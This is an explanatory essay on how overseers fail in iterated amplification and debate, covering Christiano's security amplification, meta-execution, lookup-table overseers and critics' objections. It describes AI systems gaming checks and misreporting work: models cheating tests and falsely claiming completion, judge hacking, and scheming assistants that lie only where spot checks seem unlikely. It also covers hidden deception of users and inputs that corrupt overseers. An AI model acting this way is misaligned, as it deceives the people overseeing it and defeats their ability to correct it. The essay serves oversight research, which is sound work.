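# How Overseers Fail in Iterated Amplification and Debate

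## How amplification and debate rely on an overseer

Iterated amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check by themselves. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. Each method gives an overseer some AI help and then trains a model on the overseer's decisions. The overseer is a human, or an AI system standing in for one, whose judgement supplies the training signal or the final verdict. Faults in that judgement therefore affect both methods, and the AI help the overseer relies on may also be wrong.

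### Why supervision gets hard

Machine learning needs a signal that separates good behaviour from bad. In Go, the score provides it. People can also provide it by labelling photographs, or by choosing the better of a robot's two attempts at a backflip, even if they could not control the robot through a backflip themselves. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that one person can neither perform nor judge, such as choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Trainers could wait ten years to see which design worked, but a model learns very little from one result a decade. They tend to use a measurable proxy instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a capable model trained hard on that proxy may learn to manipulate the users who give the ratings.

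UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term scalable oversight for the problem of correctly rewarding behaviour that humans cannot efficiently judge. The problem gets worse as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) contains a numerical treatment that rates overseers and the systems under them on the Elo scale, as chess federations rate players. In its examples oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time against systems 400 points stronger than the baseline overseer, and less often beyond that. (At a gap of 400 points the stronger of two chess players should take about ten points out of eleven.)

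### One round of amplification

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday this February. In amplification, an overseer, H, receives the question and may consult several copies of the current model, X, called assistants. H first asks a smaller question, such as what a fortnight in Bali would cost, and reads the reply. H then asks what the weather is like there in February, and after that whether a new passport would arrive in time. Finally, H combines the replies into one answer, Bali.

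The last step of the round is distillation. Working through a string of assistants is slow, so the trainers use each question and its combined answer to train X to answer without subquestions. If Amplify(H, X) stands for H working with the assistants, the next model is Distill(Amplify(H, X)). This model is a slightly better assistant, so H can use it on slightly harder questions in the next round. In the first rounds, X answers at random and H has to ignore it, so X starts by learning what H can do alone.

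*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used its neural network many times to search for a good move and then trained the network to predict the result of the search. Go has rules that determine who won, but nothing outside the amplification loop determines what a good answer is, so no external score will correct the human H if H weighs things badly. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the objective is only implicit in how H coordinates the copies of X.

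Suppose the assistant with the passport question replies that a passport takes ten days, when it actually takes eight weeks. H sees only the reply. H settles on Bali, and the question and answer go into the training data without being marked as wrong. The next X learns the mistake as though it were H's considered judgement, and may give it as a subanswer when H works on a larger question, such as a travel plan for the whole year. To save the overseer's time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to predict H's subquestions and final answers, and used it to generate the training data in H's place. That model would also learn how H handles bad replies, whether carefully or carelessly.

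If the loop ran for many rounds with no loss in distillation, X would approximate an enormous team of copies of H. This idealised limit is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, on the podcast AXRP (2021), described it as how a human would answer if they could put subquestions to copies of themselves, who could put subquestions to further copies, and so on. If everyone asks ten subquestions, the third level down has a thousand copies. HCH is useful in arguments because it leaves out the training process. Every assistant in it is a copy of H, so a wrong answer about passports is H's own mistake, made one level down.

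### One debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains its game using the question of where to go on holiday. Two debaters see the question and each states an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The overseer, called the judge in a debate, reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing as the winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater towards whatever wins more often. After training, the opening answer can be used without running the debate.

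The judge should not decide as soon as they feel sure. Bali looks obviously better after the opening answers because it is warmer. Alaska looks better after Alice's objection, and Bali looks better again after Bob's reply. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

Suppose Bob is wrong and the expedited service takes six weeks. His false statement reaches the judge directly, just as the assistant's false reply reached H. But Alice gains by exposing it, an incentive that no assistant has in plain amplification. If Alice does not know the true figure, or the judge does not believe it, training rewards Bob for the falsehood and makes similar statements more likely. Here too, a learned model can replace the overseer. Irving and colleagues proposed training one to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

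Debate rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If so, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues formalized this hope by replacing the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a powerful system can give H a piece of evidence x, H can answer any question of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?", and these questions make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts?", and each further turn adds another layer. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that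 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge needs to see only the one path that two strong debaters take through the tree of possible arguments, much as an amateur can tell which of two strong players won a game of Go by counting the score at the end.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge applies its test to the finished debate without error. A human judge must get the last disputed point right and be willing to give up a belief held before the debate, although people tend to rate an argument by whether it fits what they already believe (psychologists call this belief bias). The judge must also reject an argument if one of its points is refuted, even if the same debater made another point that was moving. Irving and colleagues thought there was some threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters'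 capacity limits the method in practice, and they left open whether humans are above it. The honest debater may also be unable to produce a short refutation, as happened in the human debates that *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites under the name "obfuscated arguments".

Experimenters test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser tries to convince the judge of an answer that may be wrong. In a consultancy, Bob would argue for Bali, and the judge would have to think of the passport unprompted.

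### How an overseer can fail

Random error varies from one attempt to the next. An overseer might misread a date today but read it correctly tomorrow. Even low error rates matter because amplification combines many decisions. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* gives an example in which a model misbehaves 1% of the time and a task needs ten of its decisions. If any single failure spoils the task, it fails 9.6% of the time. Repetition is a good remedy. If three overseers with independent errors decide each step by majority vote, at least two must err for the decision to be wrong. This cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.03% per decision, and the failure rate for the ten-decision task to about 0.3%.

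Systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of input comes up, and voting can make it more likely. If each overseer gets a certain kind of question wrong nine times in ten, a majority vote of three gets it wrong about 97% of the time.

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears on the difference. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, each claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. Debate therefore helped a good deal on average, but while the judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered fairly randomly over the digits, the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off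 a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so neither could show the dark gap that rules out an 8. That is probably right, but real judges will have quirks of their own, and a debater that searches for winning moves will probably find them. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate on the questions where those quirks matter.

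Corruption by an input is a worse failure than a wrong answer, because a corrupted overseer may pass the attack up in its answer to the overseer who asked, while a mistaken one only gives bad advice about Bali. An attack here is any input that makes an overseer stop behaving cooperatively, whether or not anyone designed it to. It might be a threat, or an argument that is far more persuasive than it should be. Adding copies of the overseer doesn't help if the same input would corrupt them all. For debate, Irving and colleagues relied on short statements and an alert opponent, and thought it unlikely that a single short sentence could corrupt a person. For amplification, Christiano proposed showing the overseer only small pieces of an input.

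An overseer can also choose bad subquestions. H might ask about beaches, prices and weather, receive three true answers, combine them sensibly, and still recommend Bali to someone without a passport. This is less likely in debate, because Alice has a reason to raise the passport even if the judge would never have thought of it. The choice of subquestions also affects how much work it takes to reach an answer. Irving and colleagues observed that if a judge can compare any two destinations, a two-step debate finds the best one, because a debater who opens with any other destination loses to a rival who names the best. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament, with about ten rounds for a thousand destinations. The 2018 amplification experiments did not test how well people choose subquestions, because a hand-written algorithm chose them.

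### How assistants and debaters can fail

These failures can all happen even when every assistant tells the truth. When an assistant gives a false answer, the overseer's chance of noticing depends a good deal on why the answer is false.

Honest mistakes occur regardless of what the overseer can catch, so the overseer will notice some of them. An assistant might rely on an old web page, or a debater might misread the material, as even the strong human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) could do with the stories they argued about. But these mistakes may come in clusters. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that shared weights and training data may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of different people. If three assistants all say a passport takes ten days, their answers may amount to one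 opinion, and an overseer who counts them as three adds a systematic error even though each mistake was honest.

Training produces another kind of error. It makes false answers rarer when the overseer catches them, because they earn no reward, but a false answer that the overseer likes earns as much as a true one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that after enough training, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even without any intent on the model's part. In the clearest form of this, called judge hacking, a trained model wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Current models already show cruder versions of this behavior. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to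 have finished in 29% of samples. Many such errors are fairly easy to catch now, but they could become harder to catch as tasks become harder to verify.

Bowkis and colleagues reserve the word scheming for a system that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, so a model that cheats on a coding test is not necessarily scheming. A scheming assistant could answer a hundred travel questions faithfully and lie only about the one where lying served its objective and a check seemed unlikely. Spot checks work tolerably well on honest mistakes, but they would make this assistant look more trustworthy than it is. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside in their own argument and still conclude that AI systems doing safety research could lead people to deploy a dangerous model by accident.

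In the holiday example, we can blame the assistant for giving a false answer about passports or H for accepting it unchecked, and each diagnosis calls for a different fix. How does an overseer go wrong when the help it receives is flawed? Is the overseer best modelled as a simple procedure, such as a lookup table that pairs every possible input with a fixed response? Should a safety analysis start with the overseer's failures or the assistants'?

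## Christiano's proposal to show the overseer only small pieces

Paul Christiano, who helped to devise both amplification and debate, uses himself as the overseer in his examples. He supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large team of copies of him could tolerate this, since the others would correct the one who had such a day. Christiano thinks it is probably possible to combine several agents who are probably corrigible into a group that fails less often than any of them, perhaps on one day in a billion. He calls this reliability amplification.

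Suppose that a copy reads an argument clever enough to convince him to sabotage the project. Nine more copies who read the same argument would also be convinced, so all ten would vote for sabotage. Any of them could also pass the argument on in an answer. William Saunders, a researcher who wrote an explanation of Christiano's scheme, noted that the more copies work on a problem, the likelier it is that one of them comes across a corrupting input. An adversary could also put one in the original question. Distillation preserves the weakness, because a model that imitates Christiano well will also imitate what he does when an input corrupts him.

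Christiano calls the remedy security amplification, which means combining many agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He judges security by how hard it is to find an input that corrupts the system, since weaknesses that nobody can find do little harm in practice. If each round of security amplification multiplied that difficulty, and distillation then turned the group into a single model, repeated rounds would gradually remove the weaknesses that the model inherited from the human, but not those that come from the learning process. Christiano acknowledged that the method would also not protect an overseer from the model in training, because distillation already requires an overseer who understands what that model is doing. This limits how much the proposal can help an overseer with flawed assistants, since a short answer such as "A passport takes ten days" may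 be false even though it would corrupt nobody.

### Meta-execution

In 2016, Christiano proposed meta-execution, a method in which no copy of the overseer reads the whole input. Each copy sees a message, which is a short text with pointers to other messages or to agents. The copy can mention a pointer without opening it.

Suppose the holiday question arrives with forty pages of letters and bank statements. The first copy might see only "Where should the traveller in [green] go in February?", where [green] is a pointer to the forty pages. If the copy opens the pointer, it sees another short message, with pointers to parts of the pages. It can also create a new agent, send a message to an agent and read the reply, or stop and return an answer to whoever asked. So it might ask a new copy, "Does anything in [green] rule out travel abroad?", and that copy would also divide up the pages. Each look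 or message uses one operation from a fixed budget, which might be a billion operations for the whole question. A copy that asks for help must give the helper some of its remaining operations.

The copies can divide even a single sentence this way. One copy sees a single word and answers questions about it. Another handles the sentence as "the list of words [x]", and another works with something like "the claim that [x] has property [y]". If reading some phrase would make Christiano fail, the system could still work out the meaning of a sentence containing it without any copy reading the phrase. An attacker would then need to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and the copies could make that harder by choosing their wording partly at random.

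Persuasive arguments are harder to break into pieces, because somebody has to evaluate them. Christiano hoped that copies could ask abstract questions, such as whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and then check whether a description of this reasoning still looks sound. He also said this check could fail if an argument convinced one copy, the description of how it did so convinced the next, and so on at every level. An attacker would then need to find only that one argument, however many rounds of amplification followed. Christiano was not sure that anyone should call such an argument unreasonable, and he found it very hard to think of a plausible example. His difficulty finding one is little reassurance, because the worrying arguments are those that a more capable system would think of.

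Christiano was most uncertain about whether meta-execution could work at all. He became more optimistic after spending part of a summer trying it out in a programming project. But he later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own, though he still called the basic approach to security amplification plausible.

### Why a subquery should be simpler than its parent

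The case for security needs a measure of how complex a query is, where a query is anything that one can ask over a text channel. Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a query at random. He might type random characters, or think of an event in his life and ask about it, or use any other method that isn't actively evil. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he ends up with the query Q. The complexity of Q is then

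k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, k is measured in bits. A query that Christiano would pick one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and each further bit halves the probability. Someone picking queries innocently would therefore take a very long time to find a highly complex attack. If an attacker draws queries from their own distribution η, the complexity of η is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries Q. This measures how much selection it takes to turn innocent picks into the attacker's picks.

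Half of the time, Christiano supposes, he picks a query indirectly. He first picks some other query at random, imagines answering it, and then picks one of the subqueries that come up. Let Q′ be a subquery, let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be the parent queries that lead to it, and suppose that each parent has N subqueries. The chance that he starts from a parent Qi is µ(Qi), and the chance that he then picks Q′ is 1/N. Adding up over all the parents, and halving because he uses this method only half of the time, gives

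µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qi) / 2N.

The two sides are not equal because his other methods could also produce Q′.

For Q′ to be simpler than a parent Q, µ(Q′) has to be larger than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this if Q accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the parents' total probability. With N = 16, that is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵. Somebody who saw only the subquery would need at least 32 equally likely guesses about the question behind it, so the subquery must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

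A holiday question with a complexity of 40 bits might lead to the subquery "How long does a new passport take?" If 64 equally probable questions lead to this subquery, their total probability is 2⁶ × 2⁻⁴⁰, or 2⁻³⁴. Dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁹, so the subquery has a complexity below 39 bits and is simpler than the question. If only 8 questions led to it, the same calculation would show only that its complexity was below 42 bits, and it might be no simpler than its parent. The overseer therefore needs subqueries that many different questions share. A subquery that repeats most of its parent doesn't qualify, because anyone could guess which question it came from.

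Christiano pointed out that the actual situation may be better than the inequality implies. A question usually comes from a range of possible questions, so each subquery effectively has more parents. A very simple subquery may also be more probable than its parent because people would think of it directly.

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy, and let k⁰ be the complexity of the simplest queries, which nobody can break down further. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is higher than k⁰, which would make the simplest queries all safe. The group breaks any input of complexity kᴬ or more into pieces of complexity below kᴬ, and by definition none of those pieces is an attack. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a member. If each member is itself a group, the threshold rises again for the same reason, and after enough rounds there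 may be no attack left that anyone could feasibly find.

The premises are demanding because they have to hold for every piece that a copy reads. One subquery that repeats too much of its parent might let an attack through. The inequality also covers only the subqueries that an overseer sends out, not the replies, where a flawed assistant does its damage. Christiano wrote that there was "no way" his definition of complexity was the right one. He expected a better version to require that the network of questions and subquestions be a small-set expander, which roughly means that any small set of questions links to many questions outside the set. He left that analysis for later.

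### How small the pieces would have to be

Christiano estimated how complex the simplest attack on an unaided human would be, assuming the human is a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who has been briefed on every danger anyone can think of. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random queries (about 27 bits) not to contain an attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and he did not know where in between attacks would start to appear. He based both figures on intuition, not experiment.

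He did suggest how to test the lower one. Ten people who each produce a query every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, would produce about two million in a year. Christiano guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random picking would, which would make the year's work equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries. Checking 100 million is therefore feasible, although it would take the ten people five years at the low end of his guess. He said he would be surprised if the search turned up an attack on a careful overseer, and if it did, he suspected that the overseer could learn to withstand it.

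The test depends heavily on the guessed advantage over random picking. A team that searches in the wrong places may have no advantage, and it could easily miss a kind of attack that none of its members had imagined. Even with a thousandfold advantage, ten people would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover the upper number of 10³⁰ queries. If the overseer has to read pieces much larger than the searchers can cover, confidence in its safety has to come from theory.

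Saunders worked out how much an overseer could read if Christiano's numbers were the sizes of a fixed set of permitted inputs.

| Kind of input | With 10⁸ permitted inputs | With 10³⁰ permitted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any sequence of words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any sequence of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

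Typical English allows the most words because most sequences of words never occur in it. Even so, the question "Where should we go on holiday this February, given that my passport has expired?" has fourteen words, which is more than Christiano felt safe with.

### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

Most descriptions of amplification leave readers with a different picture of the overseer, as someone who sits down with a question and thinks about it. Saunders called this person a high-bandwidth overseer. They have between fifteen minutes and a day, they read as much of the input as they can in that time, and they can read what their assistants send back. The main requirement is that they are trying to be helpful. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a small, fixed set, and this applies to the replies from assistants as well as to the original question. Anything else the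 overseer has to pass along unread. (Because the set is finite, a lookup table could take the human's place, and the overseer loses any ability that depends on seeing a task whole.)

The high-bandwidth overseer can use common sense about what people want, and can often make hard decisions well enough without an explicit theory of how to decide. Saunders thought that people could already implement some version of the scheme. But the scheme has the weakness that Christiano was trying to remove.

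The low-bandwidth overseer might fix that weakness, and Christiano claimed that the approach would then keep working as models became more capable. According to Saunders, researchers would first have to learn how to split tasks into tiny pieces while keeping the group both competent and corrigible, and they would need a clearer definition of corrigibility to tell whether they had succeeded. They would also have to write down procedures for the philosophical reasoning that a person does by judgement. A high-bandwidth overseer might do at least some of this work while the system was running. Saunders thought that in the low-bandwidth version, humans work out how to reason explicitly and the AI learns from that, so it is no longer accurate to say the AI learns to reason from humans.

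Saunders warned against counting the advantages of high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight at once. Someone might picture a high-bandwidth overseer, find the scheme understandable and plausible, and then become more confident on hearing that Christiano thinks it could work. On Saunders's reading, however, Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version most likely to work, so that person would be using his opinion of one design as evidence for another. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano's replies to his objections answered part of each one but, Yudkowsky thought, made some other difficulty worse, and he could not see any single concrete set-up in which the whole scheme worked.

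The distinction made Saunders more nervous about amplification, but he still saw reasons to study high-bandwidth overseers. Christiano thought it might be possible to make the final distilled model secure even if its overseer was not. Experiments with high-bandwidth overseers can also provide evidence against the low-bandwidth version, because people who cannot solve a problem by dividing it into fifteen-minute tasks will not solve it by dividing it into ten-word tasks.

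### From corrigible members to a corrigible group

Even if the security argument holds and no copy ever reads an attack, the group may still misbehave, as Christiano showed with an example. A copy asks, "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each copy answers honestly and means well. But the description is only approximate, and the second question makes the group search for the behavior that best fits it. Suppose the description includes a traveller's love of beaches but omits her hatred of debt. The best plan by that description is an expensive resort. If she would cancel on seeing the price, the best plan also hides the price from her, even though no copy intended to deceive her.

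Christiano distinguished incorrigibility from an ordinary mistake when Wei Dai, a close critic of his scheme, questioned him. Dai imagined a user telling an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacking into a bank because it does not know that the user would find this immoral. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a competent system would probably avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack to keep the user from stepping in.

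Christiano's remedy was to change the second question, so that a copy asks what to do given that the description is its best guess about what the user values. Since the guess may be wrong, an agent that asks this has a reason to check with the user and to leave her able to correct it. Christiano added that a copy should recognise as bad any step in a plan that takes away the user's power to intervene. This is difficult under meta-execution, because a copy that sees only "do [x] before [y]" cannot tell that [x] would lock the user out unless another copy has looked inside [x] and mentioned it. Christiano admitted that he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible, and he called the theory of incorrigibility an important open problem.

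Christiano also worried about patterns of behaviour that spread through the group. A large group in effect selects the patterns that spread best, and some of these might come to pursue goals of their own. He thought reliability and security amplification could probably deal with this if researchers applied them to whole groups, but he found the subject confusing and said the tools to analyse it were missing.

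When Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, one commenter objected that meta-execution is Turing-complete, meaning that it can run any program a computer can run, given enough time and memory. An attacker could put a program into the input, and the copies might carry it out one harmless step at a time. A limit on the budget would stop only the programs that were too long for it. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* suggests that designers would also find it hard to rule out Turing-completeness. It catalogues software that turned out to be Turing-complete by accident, a property that often leads to serious security problems. Saunders added that limiting what each copy sees may make malicious inputs harder for the system to detect, so the system could become less secure overall even as each copy became more secure. Another forum user imagined giving each person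 only the work of a single logic gate. Such a person would be almost impossible to corrupt, but enough of them make a computer, which could still run an unsafe program.

Corrigible members are therefore not enough, and the result depends a good deal on which questions they ask one another. Christiano also looked for a property of the whole group. *Towards formalizing universality* defines "ascription universality", which a question-answering system has if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A group with this property should be able to find out whatever a harmful process inside it knew. Christiano came to believe that whether amplification is aligned depends largely on whether HCH has this property.

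Some years after these exchanges, a forum user asked why people rarely talked about security amplification and meta-execution any more, having found only one passing reference to either in three years. The user wondered whether researchers had decided the problem was unimportant, whether it was too hard, or whether there were too many approaches and too few people. One person replied that the proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well. Christiano's conclusion that meta-execution could not work alone is probably another reason.

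## Whether a human overseer can be treated as a lookup table

A table of recorded responses could replace Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer, H. Suppose that each copy of H can receive only 100 million different messages, where a message includes everything H sees, and that H has no memory of earlier ones. Researchers could show H each message and record the response, which might be an answer, a request to open a pointer, or a subquestion for another copy. If H's responses to a message vary, they could show it many times and have the table give each response as often as H did. A group of these tables would behave like a group of copies of H. Saunders concluded that someone who doubts that lookup tables could do a task, however many work on it, should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

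Recording the table would be slow but possible. Showing each message once, for 30 seconds, would take about 400 years of full-time work, or about four years for a hundred people. An overseer who reads whole pages also has a finite set of possible inputs, but there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible pages of 250 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. It is still true that this overseer is a lookup table, but the description isn't useful because nobody could record or check the table.

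A small table can be enough to solve large problems. A child who has memorised the times table and the rules for carrying can multiply numbers of any length, because long multiplication splits into steps that need nothing else. The proposal depends on whether the tasks people care about also split into steps that a small table can handle.

### Wei Dai's translation example

Wei Dai thought that overseers who each see only a small piece of a text could not make full use of their skill at translation. Someone fluent in French and English can translate a sentence at once but usually can't explain how. Dai compared this skill to information in the connection weights of a neural network, which can be accessed only by giving the network the kind of input it learned from. For a translator, that means whole sentences in context. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and a fluent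 reader who reads that someone sliced an *avocat* into a salad may not even notice the other meaning. Someone who sees only the word can list both meanings and imagine a sentence for each, but can't tell which one fits.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argued that corrigibility may depend on the same kind of skill. He wrote that when he tries to be corrigible, he models the user from what he knows about her and about people in general to work out what she means. He then looks for a course of action that balances her request against her values and, most importantly, keeps her in control. He could not spell out much of the knowledge and judgement this takes.

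Suppose the traveller writes, "Just book whatever you think is best." An assistant who has read all her letters might see that she is tired of choosing, but would still ring her before spending her savings. An overseer who sees only one short instruction and pointers to everything else might book the most expensive resort because the instruction allows it. Dai expected an overseer who had learned only from small pieces to be too literal, and to misread ambiguous requests without noticing the ambiguity.

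Part of the disagreement was over the word "corrigible", which Dai later noted he had not used quite as Christiano did. Christiano does not count an honest misunderstanding as incorrigible, so in his usage the lost knowledge mainly threatens the group's competence. Saunders thought that overseers who see a lot might be competent but end up optimising for bad outcomes, while overseers who see very little might avoid that but be incompetent. He was not sure that any point in between was good enough on both counts.

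### What Christiano was willing to lose

In *Universality and security amplification*, the post to which Dai was replying, Christiano conceded that people who can use a skill without seeing how it works cannot break it into pieces, but he proposed "to go on breaking tasks down anyway". If the task were translation, quality would fall, and after enough rounds of amplification the group might know no French and be able to recommend only consulting a dictionary. In effect, an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries would have replaced the original human.

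The group could make up for some of this by learning to use outside sources, including human experts. Dai had two objections. First, if the group learns from outside how to understand language and how to be helpful, it is unclear what the group adds over ordinary machine learning from the same sources. Second, the experts are also human, so the original problem returns. Showing them large chunks of a task risks corrupting them, and the group would then learn a corrupted idea of helpfulness, but it wouldn't learn enough from showing them small chunks. Dai concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

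Christiano called this objection reasonable but not decisive. He hoped only that the reduced overseer would be a starting point that became more competent with each round of amplification and never started optimising against the user. He did not expect it to be good at modelling users or spotting ambiguities.

This hope requires the reduced overseer to be universal, by which Christiano meant that enough copies could form groups of any level of intelligence without getting stuck. A universal group might still fail at tasks one person can do, such as translating French, because it lacks the necessary knowledge. But if the reduced overseer is universal, the simplest queries form a "core" for reasoning. Someone could record a human's responses to those queries in a giant table, and using the table enough times would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour.

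Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand, and a 50% chance that it would use a messy core learned from humans. He thought an explicit core would look something like an account of how people go about answering philosophical questions, such as which decision theory is correct, and would not contain the answers. An explicit core would also make the scheme much easier to analyse.

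Universality also bears on whether an overseer would notice flawed help. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asked whether some kinds of reasoning work even though humans fundamentally cannot understand them, and he thought that both debate and amplification might depend on the answer. Suppose a trained model recommends a route after calculating that border guards are likely to turn the traveller back. A group better informed than the model would estimate that risk at least as well, so it would know about the risk even if the model left it out of the recommendation. No fixed group can be better informed than every possible computation, because there is always a larger computation. Christiano therefore allowed the group's resources to grow with the computation it has to check.

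Christiano's most concrete evidence that small pieces might be enough came from a game inspired by Irving's work on debate. Two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds of the game, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. He thought this strongly suggested that amplification could classify the image by following the same tree of claims upwards from the pixels.

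OpenAI gave a similar intuition for its experiment with handwritten digits, that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that convincingly demonstrate a lie. But in both games the debaters see the whole image, and Christiano's players could recognise a cat at a glance. His game is therefore better evidence for debate than for amplification, where no copy sees the whole image and the group would have to search for the edges of an ear that a debater can point to.

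Dai pressed Christiano on how a group would translate a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who could not sit still. Christiano suggested trying each way of cutting the sentence in two, asking for the likely meanings of each half and then how plausible each combination was. He was not sure that the group could find the less obvious reading without searching a very large database or deliberately looking for nearby meanings.

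It was also unclear how the group would recover from its own mistakes. Training can adjust all the weights of a neural network after a bad translation, but H's responses are fixed, so a wrong idea about grammar would recur in every copy. Christiano proposed adding the failure to a store of experience for the copies to consult, though he wasn't sure exactly what the mechanism should look like. Dai also pointed out that current models can learn translation from pairs of sentences, whereas a model in this scheme would first have to learn the linguistics behind H's questions, which might be harder. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on iterated amplification.

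Dai asked whether overseers who cannot use any of these native abilities are just "human transistors" running an algorithm that researchers could put on a computer. Christiano replied that amplification would still be useful because the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, and amplification could turn it into something competitive. He also argued that a person limited to small inputs has much more expressive power than anything programmers could write by hand. He thought speed was the more important reason, which means that some versions of his scheme could leave out the human altogether.

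### Three ways to picture H

Saunders later described three ways to picture H in HCH. In one, H is an ordinary worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The worker reads a question of reasonable length, asks other workers subquestions and combines their replies. The case for safety is that these workers mean well, reason as humans do, and write to one another in ordinary language that somebody can monitor.

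In the lookup-table picture, a team of AI safety researchers writes down 100 million queries that it believes capture all human reasoning, along with the subquestions to ask for each query and some simple code to combine the answers. The human overseer, H, is then a call to this table. The case for safety no longer depends on any worker's good intentions, since the researchers can take as long as they like over each entry, test the system and prove things about it. A table of the same size that recorded one person's quick responses would have none of these advantages.

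In Saunders's remaining picture, a worker has carefully studied a manual, written by the same team, on how to divide up questions corrigibly. He compared this worker to a compressed lookup table. Nobody could write out the German for every ten-word English sentence, but a trained person can translate any of them on request. The analogy is a little awkward, because translation is Dai's example of a skill that nobody can fully write down.

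Saunders thought the picture of the ordinary worker was incomplete. He would find it hard to trust a growing group of such workers, because they might hand control to an unsafe computation, perhaps by accident. Careful preparation could help prevent this. The rules for a low-bandwidth overseer limit what H may read during the work, but researchers can still spend years beforehand training H, improving the manual and looking for queries that lead H into mistakes.

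Dai replied that the stricter pictures give up part of what attracted people to Christiano's approach. Daniel Dewey, for example, had argued that a system which learns to reason in ways humans endorse should cope better with unexpected problems than one whose designers must notice and formally solve every critical problem before they build it. With a lookup table, the designers must again anticipate every critical problem and solve it in advance. Saunders partly agreed. A worker with a manual can understand a question despite a typo, while a table fails unless its designers have added the misspelt version. They could add such versions automatically, along with a thousand questions to check whether something had gone wrong, but they would still need a way to correct every kind of faulty reasoning.

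### The comparison with bureaucracies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that even capable and well-meaning people would do well in such a structure. Some bureaucracies, such as government intelligence services, exist to help the person at the top make decisions, and in his experience they are as dysfunctional as any other. Most of their staff are trying to help. Wentworth thought these bureaucracies fail mainly because problems are hard to divide neatly unless somebody has already found a way to do it. People who don't know the subject also struggle to tell whose answer is best. If the traveller's original question doesn't convey what she wants, nobody further down can correct it.

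Another forum user replied that most of this showed only that HCH would be inefficient. H could be a team of carefully chosen people. Instead of dividing the question immediately, they could pass it on whole to something like a scientific community, with many groups trying different approaches and criticising one another's work. More than 99% of the effort could go into catching errors. An ordinary bureaucracy, by contrast, has to pay for error correction, and its members do not all share the same values.

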